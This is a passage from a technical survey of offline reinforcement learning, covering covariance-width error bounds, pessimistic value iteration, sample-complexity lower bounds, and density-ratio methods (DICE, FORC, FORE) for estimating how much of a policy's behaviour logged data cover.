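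If we add a third feature that is zero in every record, the query $(0,0,1)$ gets width 1, which comes from the regulariser alone. This width would be 10 with $\lambda=0.01$ and 0.1 with $\lambda=100$. At $\lambda=100$, $(0,1)$ would get 0.098, so a direction with four records would look almost the same as a direction with none. A simple precaution is to recompute the widths with a much smaller $\lambda$. Widths in recorded directions then change little, while widths in directions with no records grow like $1/\sqrt\lambda$.

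The width also detects unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose a driving log has 52 records of fast driving on dry roads and 52 of slow driving on wet roads. The features are a constant 0.5, a speed feature (0.5 for fast, $-0.5$ for slow) and a road feature (0.5 for dry, $-0.5$ for wet). With $\lambda=1$, every recorded pair has width 0.14, while fast driving on a wet road has width 0.71. A check on the range of each feature would miss this combination, because each of its three feature values occurs in at least half of the records.

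Jin and colleagues also interpret the width in Bayesian terms. If the unknown coefficients have a Gaussian prior and the noise is Gaussian with variance one, a new record at the query would add $\tfrac12\log(1+\text{width}^2)$ of information about the coefficients. In the example, one record in the empty third direction would add about 70 times as much information as one more record at $(1,0)$.

### Why the width bounds the error at every pair

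Take any function $V$ of the next state with values between 0 and 1, such as the function that is 1 in dangerous states and 0 elsewhere. In a linear MDP, its expected value after $(s,a)$ is $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$, where $\theta=\sum_{s'}\mu(s')V(s')$. The verifier estimates $\theta$ by regularised least squares,

$$\hat\theta=\Lambda^{-1}\sum_{i}\phi_i V(s'_i).$$

Each observed value is its expectation plus noise, $V(s_i')=\phi_i^\top\theta+\epsilon_i$. Substituting this, and using $\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top=\Lambda-\lambda I$, gives the exact error of the prediction at the query:

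$$\phi^\top\hat\theta-\phi^\top\theta=\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\Big(\sum_i\phi_i\epsilon_i-\lambda\theta\Big).$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that $|\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}u|\le\|\phi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}\|u\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$ for any vector $u$. Hence

$$|\phi^\top\hat\theta-\phi^\top\theta|\ \le\ \|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}\Big(\big\|\textstyle\sum_i\phi_i\epsilon_i\big\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}+\lambda\|\theta\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}\Big).$$

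The query appears only in the width, so a single bound on the bracket limits the error at all pairs at once, including pairs that never appear in the data. This is much stronger than the model error bound in the first section, which limited only an average over the data distribution, but it depends on assuming linearity.

The bracket has a noise term and a regulariser term. If feature vectors have length at most 1, Jin and colleagues show that, for a fixed $V$, the noise term is at most $\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)+d\log(1+n/\lambda)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The regulariser term is at most $\sqrt{\lambda}\,\|\theta\|$, and under their scaling of the features $\|\theta\|$ is at most $\sqrt d$. Their proof allows records to depend on one another, so whoever collected the data may have chosen each action based on everything recorded before, as long as every next state came from the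 environment's true dynamics.

For the example with 104 records, two features and 95 per cent confidence, the noise term is at most 3.9 and the regulariser term at most 1.4. The error bound is then 0.53 at $(1,0)$ and 2.4 at $(0,1)$. A probability cannot be wrong by more than 1, so the second bound is uninformative and the first is nearly so. Reducing the bound at $(1,0)$ to 0.05 would take about 17,000 records. In the third direction, which has no data, adding more records like these would not help, because the fitted coefficient would stay at zero and the error would equal the full true coefficient.

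Over several steps the constant becomes larger. With rewards between 0 and 1, a run of $H$ steps and $n$ recorded runs, Jin and colleagues use

$$\beta=c\,dH\sqrt{\log(2dHn/\xi)}$$

for a guarantee that holds with probability at least $1-\xi$. The factor $H$ is there because the quantity to predict, the reward still to come, can be as large as $H$. One might expect $\sqrt d$ instead of $d$, as in the noise term above. But the function $V$ is now itself an estimate from the same records, so the bound has to hold for every function that the procedure could have produced. Splitting the data and using a fresh part for each step removes the extra $\sqrt d$, at the price of fewer records per step.

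The proof requires $c$ to be about 22 or more. In the small example, this makes $\beta$ about 130, while the direct calculation gives 5.3, so a verifier who wants usable numbers should compute the constant for their own case. Alternatively, they can use the width only to rank queries and choose a cut-off by experiment, which a later section covers.

### From a single pair to a whole policy

A verifier judges policies, and a policy visits many pairs. Suppose the verifier estimates the policy's total reward by running the least-squares step backwards from the end of the run. The error in the total is the sum, over steps, of the one-step errors at the pairs where the policy really goes. It is therefore at most

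$$\beta\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_\pi\big[\|\phi(s_h,a_h)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}\big],$$

which is $\beta$ times the policy's average width, added up over the steps.

If the procedure does not clip its estimates, each one-step error is the inner product of the feature vector and a fixed vector of coefficient errors, so the average error depends only on the average feature vector. The bound then still holds if we replace the average width with the width of the average feature, $\|\mathbb E_\pi[\phi(s_h,a_h)]\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$, which is never larger. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measure coverage this way, up to a factor of $\sqrt n$.

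The two scores can differ sharply when unknown effects cancel. In an example that Golowich and Moitra use to explain one of their proofs, two actions have features of about $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, and all records lie along $(0,1)$. The reward coefficients are either $(1,1)$ or $(-1,1)$, so one action has a reward of 2 and the other has a reward of 0, but the data cannot be used to tell which. A policy that picks each action half the time has a mean reward of 1 in both cases. Its average feature is $(0,1)$, which the data cover well, but its average width is large. The width of the average feature is therefore the right score for a claim about mean reward, but it would be misleading for a claim about a particular action's outcome.

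Theorists often summarise a policy's coverage in one number that does not depend on the size of the dataset. Let $\Sigma_\pi=\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[\phi\phi^\top]$ be the second moment of the features under the policy's occupancy, and $\Sigma_D$ the same matrix under the data distribution. The relative condition number is

$$\kappa_\pi=\max_{x}\frac{x^\top\Sigma_\pi x}{x^\top\Sigma_D x}.$$

The coefficient $\kappa_\pi$ is the largest ratio, over all directions $x$, of how strongly the policy uses $x$ to how strongly the data use it. In the example, the data put 100/104 of their weight on the first direction and 4/104 on the second. A policy that visits both equally has ratios of $0.5/(100/104)=0.52$ and $0.5/(4/104)=13$, so $\kappa_\pi=13$.

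In *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, Uehara and Sun (2021) trace the idea to work on online learning and extend it to several kinds of environment, including low-rank MDPs, where the definition uses the true, unknown features. A later section covers the problems with widths computed on learned features. The relative condition number is never larger than the concentrability coefficient, and the two are equal when each pair has its own coordinate. When pairs share features, the two can differ greatly. For example, if the policy visits only pairs that are missing from the data, and splits its visits equally between pairs with features $(1,0)$ and pairs with features $(0,1)$, the concentrability coefficient is infinite but $\kappa_\pi$ is still 13.

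It is tempting to replace the maximum with the trace $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_D^{-1}\Sigma_\pi)$, which adds up the ratios over directions instead of taking the largest. In the example the trace is 13.5, hardly different from 13. But the two agree only up to a factor of $d$. For a policy that behaves exactly like the data, $\kappa_\pi$ is 1 and the trace is $d$, so with 500 features a verifier who mixed them up would take perfect coverage for poor coverage. The trace has a use of its own, because divided by $n$ it limits the average squared width. This links all the scores for the policy that visits both directions equally:

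| Score | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the average feature | $\Vert\mathbb E_\pi\phi\Vert_{\Lambda^{-1}}$ | 0.229 |
| Average width | $\mathbb E_\pi\Vert\phi\Vert_{\Lambda^{-1}}$ | 0.273 |
| Root of the average squared width | $\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_\pi\Lambda^{-1})}$ | 0.324 |
| Limit from the relative condition number | $\sqrt{d\,\kappa_\pi/n}$ | 0.500 |

Each score is an upper bound on the one above it. Like the concentrability coefficient, all four depend on the policy's real occupancy.

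### Pessimistic value iteration

The best-known use of the width is pessimistic value iteration, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues. It starts at the last step of the run and works backwards. At each step it regresses the reward plus the estimated value of the next state on the features, and then subtracts $\beta$ times the width from every prediction. It clips the result to the possible range, from zero to the number of steps left, and takes the action with the highest value. In a linear MDP the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\xi$,

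$$V^{\pi^\star}-V^{\hat\pi}\ \le\ 2\beta\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}\big[\|\phi(s_h,a_h)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}\big],$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the optimal policy.

Only the optimal policy's widths appear on the right-hand side, although the algorithm does not know that policy. Without the penalty, the bound would need a second term for errors along the learned policy's path, the kind that misled the greedy learner with the two slot-machine arms in the first section. The penalty is at least as large as the error at every pair, so the algorithm never overstates a value and the second term cannot increase the loss. If the data cover $\pi^\star$ in every direction it uses, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

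Jin and colleagues also prove that, for any algorithm, there is a linear MDP and a dataset where the expected loss is at least a constant times the same sum of widths. Their hard case is close to a choice between two coins with unknown bias. The width therefore reflects a real shortage of information, up to the factor $\beta$, and not just the method of proof.

*VIPeR* (2023) tests the principle on a difficult linear MDP with runs of 20 to 80 steps. A greedy method that ignores uncertainty failed to learn from the data, while a method that subtracts the width did well. A randomised form of pessimism that never computes or inverts the covariance matrix also did well, but it needed about 400 recorded runs to catch up.

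The algorithm can be turned into a verifier by having it take the queried policy's action at each step instead of the best action. The result is then a lower bound on the queried policy's value, by the same argument used to show that the learner's values are underestimates. Adding the width instead of subtracting it gives an upper bound, for instance on the expected number of dangerous steps. The verifier can compute both bounds from the data alone, without knowing the policy's occupancy, because the backward recursion propagates the penalties along every path the policy might take. However, the interval may be very wide, since every step adds another multiple of $\beta$.

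### When only the values are linear

The derivation of the error bound used linear transitions to conclude that the expected value of *every* function $V$ is linear in the features. Many methods assume less, namely that the value functions of policies are linear:

$$Q^\pi_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta^\pi_h,$$

where $Q^\pi_h(s,a)$ is the expected reward from step $h$ on, after taking $a$ in $s$ and then following $\pi$. This seems to be all that a verifier needs, as the claim concerns the value of one policy. For a single step it is indeed enough, and ordinary least squares works whenever the data cover all directions.

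*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) shows that scoring coverage with known features fails badly over many steps. The paper assumes that every policy's value function is linear in the features and that the second moment of the data's features is $I/d$ at every step, the most even coverage possible for vectors of length at most 1. Even so, estimating a policy's value to within a constant error, with probability 0.9, can take on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples, where $d$ is the number of features and $H$ is the number of steps. With 20 features and 10 steps, that is $10^{10}$ samples.

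The construction has $m=d/2$ ordinary states and one special state at each step. The data include both actions in every ordinary state, and each of these state-action pairs has its own feature coordinate. The special state never appears in the data. Its feature vector has length 1 and puts equal weight on the $m$ coordinates for the first action, so each of those entries is $1/\sqrt m$. If the first action has value $q$ in every ordinary state, linearity makes the special state's value $m\cdot q/\sqrt m=\sqrt m\,q$.

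The first action leads from every ordinary state to the next step's special state. One step earlier, the first action therefore has value $\sqrt m\,q$ in every ordinary state, and the special state there has value $m\,q$. Unseen rewards in the special states make up the difference. Going back through all $H$ steps multiplies the value by $m^{H/2}$. The only informative records are noisy rewards of $+1$ or $-1$ at the last step, whose mean is either 0 or $m^{-H/2}$. The policy's value is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Because the two means are so close, telling them apart takes on the order of $m^H$ of these rewards.

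A run that starts in the special state stays in special states until the end, whatever the policy does, so the policy's missing mass is 1 and its concentrability coefficient is infinite. The covariance test does not detect this lack of coverage. With a million records per step, 20 features and $\lambda=1$, every recorded pair and every special state has width 0.0045, and the relative condition number is only 20.

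This environment is not a linear MDP. If it were, the transition probabilities out of a special state would have to add up to $\sqrt m$ instead of 1, for the same reason that $(0.6,0.8)$ could not occur in the earlier example. In a linear MDP, a single vector $v$ satisfies $\phi(s,a)^\top v=1$ for every pair, and the verifier can check for such a vector using only the features of the data and the queries. This check can refute linearity but not establish it, because adding a constant feature makes any feature map pass.

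Wang, Foster and Kakade also describe two conditions that avoid this problem. The first is that the data resemble the queried policy closely enough at each step. Their error bound contains a product of ratios, one per step, each comparing the features one step ahead under the policy with the features in the data. In the hard example each ratio is about $d/2$, so the product grows exponentially with the number of steps. The second is a stronger structural condition called completeness. It requires that, for any linear function of the next state-action pair's features, the current reward plus the function's expected value under the policy is also linear in the current pair's features. Linear MDPs satisfy this for every policy.

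### Bounded density ratios do not repair the problem

The concentrability coefficient is infinite in this example, but even a small coefficient does not guarantee that an algorithm can learn from few samples. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove that an algorithm may need on the order of $S^{1/3}$ samples, where $S$ is the number of states, even when the coefficient is at most 16 for every policy and the algorithm is given just two candidate value functions, one of which is correct.

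In an example from Foster and colleagues, one action in the starting state leads to a random member of a hidden subset of intermediate states. Each member of the subset leads to a rewarding state $X$ with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise to a worthless state $Y$. The remaining intermediate states are unreachable but still appear in the dataset, and they lead to $Y$ or a third state $Z$. In one version of the example, half of the intermediate states belong to the subset and $\alpha=1/4$. In the other, a quarter belong to it and $\alpha=1/2$. A random intermediate state therefore leads to $X$ one time in eight in both versions. The action is worth twice as much in the second version, but the data look the same until states start to recur. Foster and colleagues call this problem over-coverage, because records of irrelevant states obscure the relevant ones. They note that the lower bound also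 applies to evaluating a given policy.

The hidden subset is consistent with the model-based guarantee from the first section. That guarantee depends on $\log|\mathcal P|$, the logarithm of the number of candidate models, which is of order $S$ here because the number of possible subsets grows exponentially with $S$. Even with few candidate value functions, there can be enormously many possible dynamics, so a verifier must restrict the dynamics to avoid the barrier.

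Unreachable states in a dataset are somewhat artificial. A second lower bound by Foster and colleagues avoids them, but it uses data from only the first steps of each run. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, closed this gap for policy evaluation, using complete runs of a single behaviour policy. They showed that even when the concentrability coefficient for all policies grows only like $H^3$, the number of runs needed for evaluation can grow exponentially with $H$.

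They explain that an evaluator that knows only the candidate value functions cannot distinguish states to which every candidate assigns the same value. In a large state space, where states almost never recur, the best it can do is pool them. Pooling creates an averaged environment in which the policy may appear to reach states it never actually reaches. In the example with the hidden subset, the pooled intermediate states lead to $Z$ with probability $3/8$, although the real policy never reaches $Z$. The data do not contain $Z$, so the density ratio in the pooled environment is infinite. Jia and colleagues prove that this pooled ratio, rather than the ordinary one, determines how much data evaluation needs.

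### Approximate structure and partial coverage

Real features satisfy completeness at best approximately. Golowich and Moitra measure the violation by the inherent Bellman error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}$. To compute it, one takes a linear value function, adds the current reward to the expected value of the best next action, and asks how far the result is from the nearest linear function. The inherent Bellman error is the largest such distance. For a given comparison policy $\pi$, their algorithm finds a policy that falls short of it by at most

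$$\mathscr C_{\pi}\cdot\mathrm{poly}(d,H)\cdot\Big(\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}}+\frac1{\sqrt n}\Big),$$

where $\mathscr C_\pi$ adds up the widths of the policy's average features over the steps, scaled by $\sqrt n$.

More data shrink only the second term. The square root makes the first term large even when the violation is small, so a violation of 0.01 contributes 0.1 before the other factors multiply it. With data that cover the whole state space, the loss is only proportional to $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}$. Golowich and Moitra prove that no offline algorithm can avoid the square root in general, even with two features and two steps.

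The difficulty arises when a learner chooses between the two actions with features near $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$. If it uses only the recorded direction $(0,1)$, it compares their second entries, and a perturbation of size $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}$ determines which is larger. It then picks one action and loses the cancellation between first entries that made the mixed policy safe. Deliberately mixing the actions solves this small case, but other states in the full construction make mixing perform poorly too.

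Learning can be hard even with exact completeness. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) gives an example that assumes it, along with four candidates for the optimal value function, one of them correct, and data that cover the optimal policy with a density ratio of at most 2. The learner first chooses between two actions whose average rewards differ by $\Delta$. The better action leads to a group of states where the learner can tell from the data how to continue well. The other leads to a group where the only action that earns a reward never appears in the data. The candidates give all states in both groups the same value, so the learner must either detect $\Delta$, which takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ samples, or wait until states recur, which takes on the order of $\sqrt S$ samples.

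Liu and colleagues conclude that, under partial coverage, estimating values and choosing a policy that is good under every possibility the data leave open are separate problems. A verifier with a fixed policy only has to estimate values, unless the safety case also claims that the policy is close to the best available.

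## Estimating how much of a policy's behaviour the data cover

Covariance width scores one state-action pair at a time, and its error bounds assume that the environment is linear in known features. Statisticians who evaluate policies from logs usually estimate the density ratio instead. They use it to weight each record so that the weighted log resembles one produced by the queried policy. If the data cover the policy, the weighted average of the recorded rewards equals the policy's average reward. The weights also provide information about coverage, because the records can represent only the part of the policy's behaviour that the data contain.

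### Weighting whole runs

The oldest kind of weight applies to a complete run. The probability of a run is a product of starting, transition and action probabilities. Dividing its probability under the queried policy $\pi$ by its probability under the behaviour policy $\pi_D$ cancels everything except the actions:

$$w(\text{run})=\frac{\pi(a_0\mid s_0)}{\pi_D(a_0\mid s_0)}\times\frac{\pi(a_1\mid s_1)}{\pi_D(a_1\mid s_1)}\times\cdots\times\frac{\pi(a_{H-1}\mid s_{H-1})}{\pi_D(a_{H-1}\mid s_{H-1})}.$$

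The verifier needs to know the behaviour policy's action probabilities for this, but not the dynamics. The formula also assumes that the behaviour policy has a nonzero probability of taking each action the queried policy might take.

The drawback is that the weights vary enormously. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with states arranged in a circle. The behaviour policy moves clockwise with some fixed probability, and the queried policy moves counterclockwise with the same probability. By symmetry, both visit every state equally often in the long run. If the probability is 0.6, each step multiplies the weight of a run by either 0.67 or 1.5. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows by a factor of 7/6 per step, so the variance is about 2,200 after 50 steps and 5 million after 100. By contrast, the density ratio of a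 single state-action pair never exceeds 1.5.

A sample of weights may not show this spread. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives an example where the true variance rises from 2.8 at 4 steps to 5.8 billion at 64 steps. The variance estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower at 64 steps than at 32, because the runs with huge weights were too rare to appear in the sample. A verifier who looks only at the observed weights may therefore be reassured when the problem is worst.

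A common refinement weights each reward only by the action ratios up to that step. According to *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019), the variance still grows at least exponentially with run length if the discount factor is close to 1 and expected rewards do not fade quickly. The variance grows only with the square of the run length if the weights are on single state-action pairs and the ratios are bounded.

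### Ratios from the flow equation

The difficulty with state-action weights is that the occupancy depends on the unknown dynamics. Estimators get around this with the flow equation, which states that a policy's visits to a pair must come either from the start of a run or from an earlier pair:

$$d^\pi(s',a')=\pi(a'\mid s')\Big[(1-\gamma)\rho(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,d^\pi(s,a)\Big].$$

In the toy machine, policy A runs a cool machine fast in 0.67 of its steps. Of this, 0.5 comes from the starts of episodes and 0.17 from hot machines that ran slow and cooled down.

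Now let $w$ be the density ratio, so that $d^\pi=w\,d^D$. Multiplying both sides by any test function $f$ of a state-action pair and adding up gives

$$\mathbb E_D\big[w(s,a)\{f(s,a)-\gamma f(s',a')\}\big]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\big[f(s_0,a_0)\big],$$

where $a'$ and $a_0$ are actions that the queried policy picks in the recorded next state and in a starting state. The verifier can estimate both sides from records and starting states. An estimator then looks for a function $w$ that makes the two sides agree for many test functions at once, typically by minimising over $w$ the largest disagreement over $f$.

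Liu and colleagues split the ratio into a state part, which they estimate in this way, and the action ratio $\pi/\pi_D$, which they assume is known. Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, removed the need to know the behaviour policy, so the log may mix records from several unknown policies. Their method gave its name to the DICE family of estimators. It uses the fact that $\tfrac12 m x^2-nx$ is smallest at $x=n/m$. If $m$ is the data's frequency at a pair and $n$ is the policy's occupancy there, the minimiser is the density ratio. The whole ratio function therefore solves

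$$\min_x\ \tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{D}[x(s,a)^2]-\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[x(s,a)].$$

The second average is over the unknown occupancy. Nachum and colleagues replace $x(s,a)$ with $\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[\nu(s',a')]$, where $\nu$ is a new function. Along a run of the policy, each subtracted term cancels the next added one, and only the start remains:

$$\min_\nu\ \tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{D}\big[(\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[\nu(s',a')])^2\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E[\nu(s_0,a_0)].$$

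At the minimum, the difference inside the square equals the density ratio. Each record has only one next state, so squaring the observed difference would bias the result when the environment's transitions are random. Nachum and colleagues therefore fit a second function by maximisation, and this function converges to the ratio.

The substitution works only with discounting. *GenDICE* (2020) extends the approach to the undiscounted case, where the flow equation determines the ratio only up to a constant factor, so another condition is needed to set the scale.

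These derivations all assume coverage. Nachum and colleagues require that the data contain every pair the policy visits and that the ratio stay below a finite constant $C$. At a missing pair, $m$ is zero and the expression to minimise becomes $-nx$, which falls without limit as $x$ grows. If the estimator caps the ratio at $C$, the minimum is at $C$. The verifier never sees this large value among the weights, because the data have no records at the missing pair.

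### What the effective sample size misses

A standard summary of a set of weights is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ if all weights are the same and falls as a few records account for more of the total weight. Suppose 990 of 1,000 records have weight 0.1 and ten have weight 90.1. The weights average 1, but the ten records account for 90 per cent of the total, and the effective sample size is 12.3. Any estimate from these weights is about as noisy as an average of 12 ordinary records, which is a clear sign that the data barely cover the policy.

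The effective sample size may not reveal that behaviour is missing from the data. Suppose the operator of the toy machine always runs it fast and switches it off as soon as it is hot. The log then contains only records of a cool machine running fast. Policy B, which always runs the machine fast, spends half its steps running a cool machine and half running a hot one, which never appears in the log. The density ratio is 0.5 for every record. After rescaling to average 1, every weight equals 1, and the effective sample size of 1,000 records is 1,000, the maximum. The average before rescaling, 0.5, would have shown that half of the policy's behaviour is missing.

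The effective sample size cannot detect policy behaviour that is missing from the data, because multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change it. It measures how evenly the data represent the behaviour they contain, so a verifier also needs the average weight.

However, many estimators routinely rescale the weights to average 1. Liu and colleagues found that this worked better in practice even where the theory does not require it. The flow equation also pushes the average towards 1, because it reduces to $\mathbb E_D[w]=1$ when $f=1$ everywhere. An estimator that enforces this constraint can never return an average of 0.5. Measuring the gap requires a method designed to let the average fall below 1.

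### Clipped occupancy

Huang, Chen and Jiang (2023) developed such a method in *Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features*. They consider runs of $H$ steps in a low-rank MDP, where $\psi^\star(s')$ is the factor of the transition probabilities that depends on the next state. Under any policy, the distribution of states after any step has the form $\langle\theta,\psi^\star(s')\rangle$ for some $d$-dimensional vector $\theta$. They call the functions in $\psi^\star$ density features, and their main result assumes that these functions are known.

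They make no assumption about coverage and instead change the quantity to estimate. Let $d^D_h(s)$ be the frequency of state $s$ in the data at step $h$, and choose a state threshold $C^s$ and an action threshold $C^a$. The clipped occupancy starts from the true starting distribution, $\bar d_0=\rho$, and continues with

$$\bar d_h(s')=\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min\{\pi(a\mid s),\,C^a\pi_D(a\mid s)\}\,\min\{\bar d_{h-1}(s),\,C^s d^D_{h-1}(s)\}.$$

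When the policy visits a state more than $C^s$ times as often as it appears in the data, or takes an action more than $C^a$ times as often, the formula removes the excess before the next step and never adds it back, so the total cannot grow. If the policy never exceeds either threshold, the formula is the ordinary flow equation without discounting.

The estimation algorithm, FORC (fitted occupancy iteration with clipping), repeats four operations for each step:

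1. **Clip.** Divide the estimated occupancy of the previous step by the estimated data density, and cap this state ratio at $C^s$. Cap the action ratio $\pi/\pi_D$ at $C^a$.
2. **Propagate.** For each record, multiply the two capped ratios and attach the product to the recorded next state.
3. **Regress.** Fit a function of the next state to these products by least squares.
4. **Multiply.** Multiply the fitted function by the estimated density of next states in the data. The result is the estimated occupancy at the new step.

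For example, suppose 100 records arrive in the same next state, 90 with a product of 0.5 and 10 with a product of 3. Their average is 0.75, so the clipped policy arrives there three quarters as often as the data do. Multiplying this average by the data's arrival frequency gives the clipped policy's arrival frequency. Regressing on the occupancies directly would fail because it would weight each previous state by how often the data visit it.

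The clipped occupancy never exceeds the true one in any state, and the two are equal if the policy stays within the thresholds. Huang and colleagues prove that FORC's estimate $\hat d_h$ satisfies

$$\sum_s|\hat d_h(s)-\bar d_h(s)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{at every step}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, given a number of runs of order

$$\frac{d\,H\,\big(\sum_h C^s_hC^a_h\big)^2\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

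up to logarithmic factors. With 20 features, ten steps, all thresholds at 10 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is $2\times10^{10}$ runs even before constants. The bound shows that the method converges and what it depends on, but it is far too loose to serve as a confidence interval.

The theorem is about the clipped occupancy, but a bound on the missing mass follows from it in one line. Since $\bar d_h$ is nowhere larger than $d^\pi_h$, and $d^\pi_h$ adds up to 1, the behaviour lost to clipping before step $h$ is exactly $1-\sum_s\bar d_h(s)$. The estimated total differs from the true clipped total by at most $\varepsilon$. Therefore

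$$\Big|\Big(1-\sum_s\hat d_h(s)\Big)-\Big(1-\sum_s\bar d_h(s)\Big)\Big|\le\varepsilon.$$

One minus the estimated total differs from the missing mass by at most the estimation error $\varepsilon$. Clipping removes all behaviour that passes through a state or action with no data, and may also remove behaviour where data are thin. So the probability that the policy leaves the data before step $h$ is at most one minus the estimated total, plus $\varepsilon$.

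This conclusion depends on the density features being correct. Huang and colleagues also assume a finite number of actions, independent records within each step and a known behaviour policy. If the behaviour policy is unknown, they suggest fitting it to the logged actions, which needs a class of policies that contains the true one. (They also treat density features chosen from a candidate set, a case for the section on learned features.)

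### Coverage relative to a threshold

The missing mass depends strongly on the thresholds. Suppose the queried policy always takes an action that the behaviour policy takes with probability 0.1, and the state thresholds clip nothing. With an action threshold of 5, clipping reduces the action's probability from 1 to $5\times0.1=0.5$ at every step, so after three steps 0.875 of the mass is missing. With a threshold of 10, the probability stays at 1 and no mass is missing.

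| Action threshold | Kept per step | Left after 3 steps | Left after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.0000001 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.512 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The data and the policy are the same in every row, but depending on the threshold, a verifier could report that the data cover the policy completely or hardly at all. A statement about missing mass therefore means little without the threshold.

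Huang and colleagues prove that the missing mass changes by at most the sum of the changes in the thresholds over the steps, so choosing the thresholds slightly wrong has a limited effect. If the threshold changes by 0.1 at each of three steps, the missing mass changes by at most 0.3. If it changes from 5 to 10 at each step, the bound is 15, which is uninformative because the missing mass cannot exceed 1.

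Raising a threshold never increases the missing mass, so a verifier can compute the missing mass for a range of thresholds and examine the curve. In this example, the curve reaches zero at 10 and stays there. If the policy instead used an action that the data never contain, some mass would be missing at every threshold. Higher thresholds make the estimates noisier, though, because they allow larger weights. In the bound above, doubling the action threshold quadruples the number of runs needed.

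### Fitting the ratio by repeated updates

FORC needs density features and a known behaviour policy, while the DICE estimators need a class of test functions rich enough to detect every wrong ratio. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) proposes FORE, which needs none of these. FORE uses the flow equation as an update rule. Each update weights the data by the current ratio, moves every record one step forward under the queried policy, mixes in the starting distribution, and divides the result by the data distribution to get the new ratio.

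For policy A in the toy machine, the calculation starts with equal weights on all records in the original log. After successive updates, the share of the weighted data at "cool, fast" is 0.90, 0.55, 0.725 and 0.6375, and the true value is 0.667. The error halves each time because the discount factor is one half. In general, van der Laan and Kallus prove that each exact update reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the distance between distributions) from the true ratio to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value.

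In a large state space, the method has to fit each update. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th recorded pair, $x_i^+$ for the recorded next state together with an action of the queried policy, and $x^0$ for a starting pair. Given the current ratio $\omega$, FORE finds a function $h$ that minimises

$$\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{h(x_i)}\Big)-(1-\gamma)\,\overline{h(x^0)}-\gamma\,\frac{\sum_i\omega(x_i)\,h(x_i^+)}{\sum_i\omega(x_i)},$$

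where the bar denotes an average over starting pairs. The last two terms raise $h$ where the policy starts and where it arrives, while the first term penalises high values on the data. The new ratio is $e^h$, rescaled to average 1. Any standard learner can do the fitting, such as a neural network or boosted trees.

The main guarantee requires the function class to contain the true log-ratio or a good approximation to it. With $d$ linear features, the statistical part of the divergence shrinks roughly as $d/n$, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ and logarithmic factors. The constant can grow exponentially with the range of log-ratios in the class, so the theorem gives a convergence rate but not a usable error bar. The guarantee also requires the true ratio to be positive wherever there are data. Policy A violates this because it never runs a cool machine slow. For such cases, van der Laan and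 Kallus suggest restricting the data to the pairs the policy uses, if these are known.

Their experiments include a two-dimensional problem with Gaussian data and a true policy value of 1.30. All three ratio estimators use the same function class, which contains the true ratio. With 10,000 records, the typical error in the value estimated from weighted rewards is 0.43 for FORE, 0.54 for DualDICE and 0.32 for minimax weight learning, another method based on test functions. FORE has the smallest error in the ratio itself. The value errors are about 25% to 42% of the true value, even though the problem is only two-dimensional and the function class is correct. The data cover the whole plane, but the true ratio grows without limit in one direction, so a few records get very large weights.

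### Stopping at the first uncovered pair

Standard FORE rescales its weights to average 1 and so cannot reveal missing behaviour. Van der Laan and Kallus therefore add a coverage-stopped version. At each update, it discards the part of the policy's behaviour that arrives where the data distribution has no probability. The ratio then converges to the discounted occupancy up to the first uncovered pair. If $T$ is the step at which the policy first reaches such a pair, the total is

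$$m_{\text{cov}}=1-\mathbb E[\gamma^{T}].$$

If each step is the last with probability $1-\gamma$, then $\mathbb E[\gamma^T]$ is the share of runs that ever leave the covered region, so $1-m_{\text{cov}}$ is the same missing mass as before. For policy B and the original log, $T$ is always 1, so the missing mass is again one half.

For rewards between $\underline r$ and $\overline r$, the policy's average reward lies between $V_{\text{cov}}+\underline r(1-m_{\text{cov}})$ and $V_{\text{cov}}+\overline r(1-m_{\text{cov}})$, where $V_{\text{cov}}$ counts only rewards before the first uncovered pair. Under policy B, the machine is therefore hot between 0 and 50 per cent of the time. This interval is wider than the 25 to 50 per cent from the earlier first-exit argument because it discards the uncovered pair, even though the data show that the machine is hot when the policy reaches that pair.

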